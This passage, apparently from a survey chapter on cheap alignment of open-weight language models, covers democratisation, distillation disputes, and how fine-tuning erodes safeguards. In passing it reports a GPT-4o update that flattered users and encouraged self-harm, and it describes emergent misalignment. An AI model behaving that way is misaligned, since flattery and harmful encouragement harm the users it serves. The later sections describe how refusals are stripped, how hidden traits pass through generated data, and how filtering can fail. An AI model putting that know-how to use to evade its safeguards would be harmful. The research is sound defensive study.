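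Human feedback is harder to make less expensive. AlpacaFarm (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with simulated feedback, so that a researcher could develop and test a method for under $200 in less than 24 hours. It used OpenAI models to simulate 13 annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random to imitate disagreement among people. Methods trained on simulated feedback ranked almost the same as they did when trained on human feedback, with a correlation of 0.98. This makes AlpacaFarm useful for comparing methods, but its simulated annotators share the weaknesses of AI judges, and it relied on OpenAI models that the company could withdraw, including text-davinci-003.

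Open-R1 shows how far outsiders can get when a developer publishes weights and a technical report but withholds the training data and code. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, began the project in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, to rebuild the missing parts in public. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Open-R1 model under the same conditions as DeepSeek's student model of that size. The scores are averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

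| Test | DeepSeek's 7B student | Open-R1's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 48.3 ± 8.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 ± 5.9 | 35.5 ± 4.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 91.5 ± 2.7 | 86.0 ± 4.5 |

Open-R1's model came within six points on every test, which is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce the distillation step. It is little evidence about whether they can reproduce the much more expensive reinforcement learning that produced R1 itself.

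The Allen Institute for AI has done the most to remove guesswork. With Tülu 3, in November 2024, it released the data, code and full recipe for turning Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, and it set some tests aside during development to detect overtuning. But Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot search it for test questions. OLMo 3, released a year later, is open from pretraining onwards, with the data and checkpoints for each stage.

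The study by Mao and colleagues depended on releases of this kind. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems, so they would have looked equal on an ordinary test. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from the first checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the second reached 55%. A replication that started from the first checkpoint could have failed even with the right code, data and settings.

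## Who gains from cheap alignment, and who keeps control?

Open weights and cheap fine-tuning let outsiders build assistants and test other people's claims about them. Supporters often call this *democratising* AI, a word with several meanings. Cheap fine-tuning has clearly let more people develop and study assistants, but it has done much less to spread the profits from AI or give the public a say in what companies build.

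### Four meanings of democratisation

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratising". The last column of the table applies this distinction to the recipes for cheap alignment.

| Meaning | Aim | What cheap recipes contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Free assistants that people can run themselves, given suitable hardware and some skill |
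| Development | More people can build, adapt and examine AI | The largest gain: a small team can now do a job that once took a company |
| Profits | The income from AI reaches people outside the leading companies | Savings for those who adapt a model, but no mechanism for sharing income |
| Governance | The people whom AI affects influence decisions about it | A way to write chosen principles into a model, but no process for choosing them |

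The four aims can conflict. For example, a tool that designs new drugs would directly help a fairly small number of researchers, but others could repurpose it to find poisons. The public might want only licensed researchers to use the tool and everyone to have access to the medicines. A company that published the tool anyway would widen use and development but override the public's wishes. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance priority over the other three aims. They argue that wider access has no democratic value in itself, and suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

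They illustrate the difference with Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended publishing the model by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling powerful technology. His argument supported spreading control of the technology but didn't address who should decide whether to publish the model. The company made that decision alone. Meta's first LLaMA models reached the public in an even less democratic way. Meta had planned to approve researchers case by case, but someone leaked the weights about a week after the announcement.

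Researchers are often vague about the word "democratisation" too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that use the word. Of these, 59% did not explain how democratisation would happen and 75% did not state its purpose. Those that gave a purpose mostly meant easier access, especially for people without expertise.

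### What outsiders have gained

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest early attempt to replace a company's paid annotators with volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant, and gave 461,292 ratings of one another's work. The organisers published all of it under a licence that allows commercial use, whereas OpenAI had kept the equivalent material for InstructGPT private.

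Other researchers quickly used it. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues at the University of Washington selected about 9,000 of the conversations and fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. They combined LoRA with a compressed copy of the model's weights, so the training fitted on one professional graphics card and took 24 hours.

University groups had little chance to do such work before 2023. Since then they have also produced much of the criticism. The Berkeley study that found imitation models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style needed a base model its researchers could train. So did the work showing that random rewards improve some Qwen models.

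Safety research often requires access to a model's weights. The researchers who traced the assistant character to a pattern of internal activity had to read and alter that activity, which they couldn't do through an online service that returns only text. Chacón Menke and Tan had to do the same to suppress refusals before testing self-critique. Seger and colleagues list this kind of outside scrutiny among the main reasons for wider development, while noting the assumption that more examiners will find more flaws. The Qwen case supports this assumption, but researchers had published many results on the Qwen models before anyone showed how unusual those models were.

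Speakers of languages that the large companies serve poorly have gained as well. For the *Aya Dataset* (2024), Singh, Vargus and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere organised about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries to write or correct some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers had earlier helped make a base model, BLOOM, which worked in 46 languages. More than 1,000 people took part, but the project also needed Hugging Face to coordinate it and the French government to pay for it.

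Without such support, a language's coverage tends to depend on how many of its speakers volunteer. English and Spanish account for about 70% of OpenAssistant's messages, and most of its 35 languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each. A thousand good examples might still be useful, since LIMA got good results with that number, but only if the base model already handles the language well. For many small languages it does not, and fine-tuning on a small dataset cannot supply what pretraining left out.

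Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which hosts over 3 million models. Huang heads the company that is buying the platform, and the figures do not separate regular users from people who signed up once. Many of the models are also adapted or compressed copies of others. Even so, the figures suggest that adapting existing models has become common.

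### Who chooses the principles?

Self-alignment seems to offer something closer to shared governance. If a page of written principles can shape a model's behaviour, a community could write its own principles instead of accepting a company's.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is the most complete attempt so far. Its developers published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data. About 40% of the pretraining text was in languages other than English, and the developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. For controversial questions, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter that draws on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used an AI judge to score the model's answers against it.

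Apertus gives a country a model that reflects local values and that outsiders can inspect. However, the project's researchers drafted the charter, rather than voters or a citizens' assembly. The project was also expensive, since pretraining the 70-billion-parameter version used up to 4,096 processors on a public supercomputer. A town or language community that wanted a model reflecting its own values would have to align someone else's base model with its principles, starting from whatever tendencies that model already had.

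Companies have also tried asking the public. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) describe this and Meta's Community Forums as promising first steps, and propose a scale of "democracy levels" to track how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decision-making. The experiment still fell short of public control, because Anthropic chose the question, selected the participants and decided how to use the answers.

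Volunteer projects have a different weakness. Seger and colleagues point out that people who choose to take part have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else. In OpenAssistant, for example, 201 of the 226 volunteers who answered a survey were men, and the median age was 26. The volunteers gave the open-model community valuable data, but nobody had chosen them to decide how an assistant should behave. Seger and colleagues favour panels like citizens' assemblies, whose members are selected at random to match the population and have time to hear from experts. Cheap alignment would make it easier to act on such a panel's decision, since training a model on an agreed document no longer takes a large budget, but the panel itself would still be expensive.

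### The case that openness leaves power where it was

Widder, Whittaker and West make the best-known argument against treating open AI as a redistribution of power, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open releases can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that this doesn't give people the other things they need to compete with the largest companies.

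A start-up can download a model for free and still depend on a few large companies at every other stage. Training a large model takes processors, which come mostly from Nvidia and run best on its own software. It also takes data, and the most valuable data is held inside companies or depends on poorly paid workers. Developers write their programs with frameworks such as PyTorch, which began at Meta, and TensorFlow, which Google created. The same few companies own the cloud services, phones and office software through which most people would use a finished model.

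Releasing a model or framework openly can strengthen the company behind it. Outsiders who build on it find its faults, write tools for it and train future employees in its use, all without pay. The company can then add these improvements to its products more easily than a rival could, because they already fit its systems. Widder and colleagues add that companies have invoked openness when lobbying, to win exemptions from regulation or to present themselves as defenders of competition.

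Alpaca was cheap only because Meta had paid for the base model and OpenAI for the teacher model. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave their work away, and any company may use it to improve a commercial product. Anyone who fine-tunes a model also has to buy or rent processors, so Nvidia earns money from small projects as well as large ones.

Dependence on a few base models has also harmed research. Many groups tested new training methods only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and drew wrong conclusions from that family's unusual behaviour. Even wealthy organisations now rely on models they did not make. For example, Apple's researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B to test whether a model could align itself from a specification.

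The suggestion that openness leaves the same companies in charge looks weaker. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They found that the share going to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply, while independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies had gained. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American ones for about 16%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same file many times, but the shift is large enough to be real.

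Power over open models has therefore moved, much of it to other large companies. Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new concentration of power. They also found that openness about training data has declined and that in 2025, for the first time, models with only open weights overtook those that met a fuller definition of open source.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts open models to make its SEA-LION assistants for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen. Changing supplier in this way is a real advantage, and it is harder for customers of a closed service. But all three suppliers are very large companies, and any of them could stop publishing new models. The weights already released would remain available but would soon fall behind newer models.

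### Who will own the main host?

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. This made control over distribution a more pressing issue, because most open models, including nearly all those outside researchers use, reach the public through the site.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer, that nobody would need Nvidia's processors to use it, and that developers could still choose their cloud service. The announcement names no outside body to enforce these promises. Nvidia has an interest in the success of open models because every company that trains or runs its own model is a potential buyer of processors. Huang says Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models.

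That interest gives Nvidia a reason to keep the site busy and attractive, but also to favour its own hardware in less visible ways, for example in which versions of a model appear first or which software works without extra effort. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department has begun asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to harm rivals. The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells its chips and invests in other companies. Nvidia has also held talks about buying, or investing more in, Reflection AI, which makes open models.

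The sale has not gone through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reports that on 4 December 2026 the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November had not stopped the plan.

Owning the site would let Nvidia influence which models newcomers find first and decide which models the site carries. It would not give Nvidia control over weights that people have already downloaded, and other sites could host copies. The choice of which models to carry could become a political question for an American owner. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on the platform in September, and two months later the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese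 models a security risk.

### May a company train on a rival's answers?

A developer can download a good base model, but needs the owner's permission to use a strong closed model as a teacher, and the largest companies refuse competitors that permission. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This was one reason Taori and colleagues released Alpaca for academic research only. It was less clear whether the terms covered Vicuna, whose developers collected conversations that other people had posted online, because a contract binds the customer who accepted it but not necessarily someone who later finds the text.

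For three years these terms were mostly a minor concern for small projects. The dispute became international in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

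Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Contracts and the alleged fraud are a firmer basis for complaint than copyright, because the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote without human authorship.

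*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column shows each total as a daily average.

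| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

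DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's figure is about five times the one in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. Either the traffic grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic later found much more of it. If Anthropic found more, the totals partly reflect how well it detected the traffic.

The US government took Anthropic's side on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It also calls DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the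 distilled data.

Some details of the advisory are reasons for caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from GPT-5, but the original R1 could not, and the advisory does not explain the discrepancy. It also lists GPT-OSS-20B among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a permissive licence.

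China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) had quoted a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The ministry's reply defends distillation in general, which Anthropic also calls legitimate and uses on its own models, but does not address the alleged false accounts. Its comparison with American use of Chinese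 models is also incomplete, because a developer who publishes weights under an open licence has usually given permission.

A stronger charge of inconsistency is that the American companies trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking, and now object when others learn from their models. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Seger and colleagues raise the underlying issue when they discuss profits, observing that generative AI draws its economic value from centuries of human work.

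The companies can answer that training on published text differs from opening false accounts to get round a contract and a regional ban. That distinction is fair, and past conduct by Anthropic would not excuse fraud against it, but the distinction does not settle who should benefit. If training on a published book is fair because the new model transforms the text, it is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answers is wrong in itself, and the case against it then rests on terms that the chatbot's owner wrote.

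Each of the main parties would gain if its account were believed. Anthropic sells a product that the Chinese models undercut, and it uses the accusations to argue for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back those competitors. The US agencies describe the threat in terms of American technological leadership. China's government is defending some of its most successful companies.

None of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to the finished models. An exchange may be one short answer or a long programming session. Epoch AI's rough figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax would imply about 7,700 tokens per exchange, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens went into training. Some may have been unrelated to training, since the US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool to develop its own software. Showing that distillation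 was the core of these companies' work would require comparing their models with versions trained without it, and no such comparison is public.

Anthropic's defences may provide some indirect evidence. EconoTimes reports that, according to the company's October update, early results showed new safeguards cutting the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If other American companies achieve the same and the agencies are right, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. Tighter chip controls could also widen the gap, so a wider gap would not be conclusive evidence.

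The defences also affect people outside the dispute. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An automated detector could flag a university group that collects several thousand answers for a training set, and the group might have no way of knowing that it was getting worse answers than other customers.

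## Do safeguards last once anyone can retrain the model?

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests, close a customer's account or withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can do none of this once it has published a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot retrieve those copies, watch how people use them or stop anyone from switching off an external filter.

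Any lasting protection has to be in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. A few hundred dollars and a thousand examples can teach a base model to behave like an assistant, and a similar effort can undo that training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can remove any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal burdensome. People also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

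### Harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early study of this problem, showed that training on the harmless instructions in Alpaca, or in Dolly, a similar collection, weakened the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. Careless training settings made the damage worse.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer assistants. They trained each one on ordinary Alpaca examples, then gave it the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the collection that Zhang used to test Constitutional AI. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o mini classified as unsafe.

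| Training on harmless examples | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

When training could change every weight, 100 examples undid most of the refusals. This training also damaged Llama's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, which tests that knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who ran any benchmark would notice. Qwen is more worrying because its MMLU score fell by less than five points after 100 examples, while its rate of unsafe answers rose by 56 percentage points.

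LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, prevented nearly all of the early damage. It helped Llama less on the larger set of 5,000 examples, which is still less than a tenth of the full Alpaca collection.

Ordinary refusal tests can also miss the damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama assistants to answer factual questions with a search engine. The training questions were harmless, and afterwards the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a test made them search before responding to a harmful request, their search queries scored up to 69.6% lower on safety than the original assistants' queries.

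A likely reason is that the training rewarded correct answers. A query that closely mirrors the question tends to find them, so the training favoured mirroring over caution. Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for queries whose activity inside the model resembled that of harmful searches. The penalty restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, used 0.3% more computing and did not reduce accuracy.

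### Why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore

One explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples with the least conflict. In most cases the model gave fewer unsafe answers than after training on a random 100, but the rate of unsafe answers was still above 52% in every version of Llama they tried. Filtering out the worst examples would therefore help, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

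Their own explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model what to do once it has recognised a harmful request, and that further training disturbs this last step. To follow the process inside the model, they calculated a refusal margin at each layer:

$$m = \max_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_t - \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for starting the answer with token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set typical of compliance. If the best refusal token scores 12 and the best compliance token scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards refusing. In the retrained Llama, the refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

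The researchers then copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the retrained one, which recovered 96.9% of the difference in margin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

A separate measurement does point to the late layers. For each test answer $i$, let $g_i$ be the list of slopes showing how the answer's log-probability changes as each weight changes. The *sharpness* of a group of weights is

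$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v\cdot g_i)^2,$$

which is large when a small change in some direction $v$ could strongly affect the $N$ answers. After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

The speed of recovery also fits this account. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training. Even without retraining, making the model begin its answer with an apology cut the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. An apology contains no information about what is dangerous, so the model must have retained that information. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady after the repair, but these benchmarks don't measure whether a repaired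 model also refuses harmless requests.

*DataShield* (2026) similarly found that after training on harmless data, models could still recognise harmful prompts but had become more compliant in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for why safeguards weaken, including that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, or that the much larger amount of pretraining outweighs it. Most of these explanations share the premise that safety training changes the model only slightly, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would also predict.

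### Faults that spread beyond the training data

Training a model on bad examples of one narrow kind can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described this effect, *emergent misalignment*, in 2025.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered each of 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

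The three models seem to have changed in similar ways. The researchers took 50 fixed pairs of answers, with one aligned and one misaligned answer in each, and measured how far training had shifted each model towards the misaligned answer. All three had shifted that way on at least 49 of the pairs. The medical model had written the answers, so its result is unsurprising, but the finance and sports models had never trained on medical advice.

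Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Changing the learning schedule did not help much, and they found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

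Checking the data for bad content would not catch everything. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model trained on a teacher model's text picks up a trait that the text never mentions. In a typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher told to be obsessed with cats writes only continuations of number sequences. A student trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

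Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5 7B. It generally appears only when the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check that explanation on the OpenAI models.

### What hobbyists risk when they train on generated answers

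The danger depends on which model wrote the answers. The Vicuna team trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations. The two models are unrelated, so hidden traits are unlikely to pass from ChatGPT to LLaMA, but faults in the content still can. However, the experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately bad data, so they don't show that the scattered mistakes in a dataset such as Alpaca would have the same effect.

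Self-alignment is more vulnerable to hidden traits because the teacher and student are the same model. The risk is small if that model is sound, but it would be greater if a hobbyist downloaded a dataset written by an altered copy of the model they were training, since reading the dataset might reveal nothing wrong. LoRA, the method that best protects refusals in small projects, may also make hidden traits easier to pass on.

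The most likely accident is still that a model stops refusing harmful requests after harmless training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that filters for toxic text miss the examples responsible because they contain nothing toxic. Adding a few dozen refusals at the end of training takes little effort, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that it often works. The developer should then repeat the safety tests with any tools the model will use. One run may not be enough, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also makes test results less consistent.

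Organisations that reuse a model someone else fine-tuned often lack the full training recipe, but must still decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small open models. The paper proposes a patch that needs no further training.

### Altered models are easy to find

Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can readily do so. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) showed that all 21 open-weight models in its main evaluation, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, could be altered to answer harmful requests while keeping most of their general ability.

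Most people who want a model without safeguards would not need to remove them themselves. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. That is only about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site, and the count probably includes many versions of the same few originals. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards had become much more accessible and popular in the preceding months.

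The count measures supply, not how many people use the models or what for. It also leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident, because developers who haven't noticed the loss won't tag them.

### Does expensive alignment last longer?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether an assistant made with a thousand examples or a page of principles loses its safeguards sooner than one made with a company's full resources. A useful test would build both from the same base model and put them through the same further training.

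The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who gave the finished Llama and Qwen assistants extra safety training before the harmless examples. One version received 256 examples of refusals and another received 10,000. After this safety training, neither version gave any unsafe answers on HEx-PHI. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers after training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly.

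| Extra safety examples | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The larger set held up better than the smaller one in all four cases, so more safety data seems to make safeguards slightly more durable. But even in the best result, the model answered three in five requests unsafely, and the smaller gaps may be partly chance, since a different random 100 Alpaca examples moved Llama's results by up to four points. The version with 256 extra examples did worse every time than the version with none, although it had looked perfectly safe before retraining. A good score before release is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after someone adapts it.

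These models had all been expensively aligned already, because Meta and Alibaba had trained them as assistants. Hossain and colleagues make a starker comparison, between finished assistants and base models with no such training. After deliberate alteration, Qwen3 assistants were on average somewhat less harmful than the corresponding base models. Llama 3 assistants were more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they had stopped refusing. If a company's entire assistant training makes so little difference after such alteration, the gap between cheap and expensive versions of that training may also be small.

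### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

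The filter works in two stages to limit the computing needed to check hundreds of millions of documents. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from specialist papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then classifies the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology that uses the same vocabulary, and the dangerous documents are removed. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

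The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. For the main part of pretraining, they dropped every document the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the second stage only for some models, and only on the more selective data at the end.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats but chosen to be fairly harmless. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

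Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of their original training data. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles also had no effect on them, though it quickly undid the best alternative safeguard in the study.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 could probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to obtain than the extra computing power. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble.

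Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer when given one, as a model with a search tool might. The researchers argue that such a model adds little, because the person could have searched for the same passage. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. An attempt to teach the models false biology did not work, and often raised their scores.

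### Where filters have fallen short

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that a version of it applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also far weaker than today's best, and larger models that learn more from each example may need stricter filters.

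How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Filters seem to work for broad fields of technical knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both observe that filters work less well for behaviour such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A model can learn abusive language without specialist documents. Filtering is also awkward for cybersecurity, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

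This distinction may explain why two sets of results appear to conflict. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless data did not restore the missing biology knowledge. But in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, fine-tuning on only safe pictures increased the rate of unsafe output in every condition, whatever the share of unsafe images in pretraining. Models trained on data with no detected unsafe images still produced some unsafe output. An image generator can perhaps combine ordinary things from its training data into an unsafe picture, while a specialist fact is much harder to assemble from unrelated text.

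*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the method by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could spare more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage. It describes filtering as difficult for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but safer than relying on today's post-training safeguards. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) warns that successful filtering does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering.

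Developers can also add safety data during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when it introduced this data, then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. In ordinary use, the data helped most when it was included from the start or from a fifth of the way through pretraining.

All of these methods are available only to organisations that pretrain their own models. The extra computing may add less than 1% to the cost of pretraining, but pretraining is very expensive, and a mistake in the filter may not be discovered until the training run is over. A small team that fine-tunes another organisation's base model has to accept whatever that organisation did not filter out.

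### Training a model to resist change

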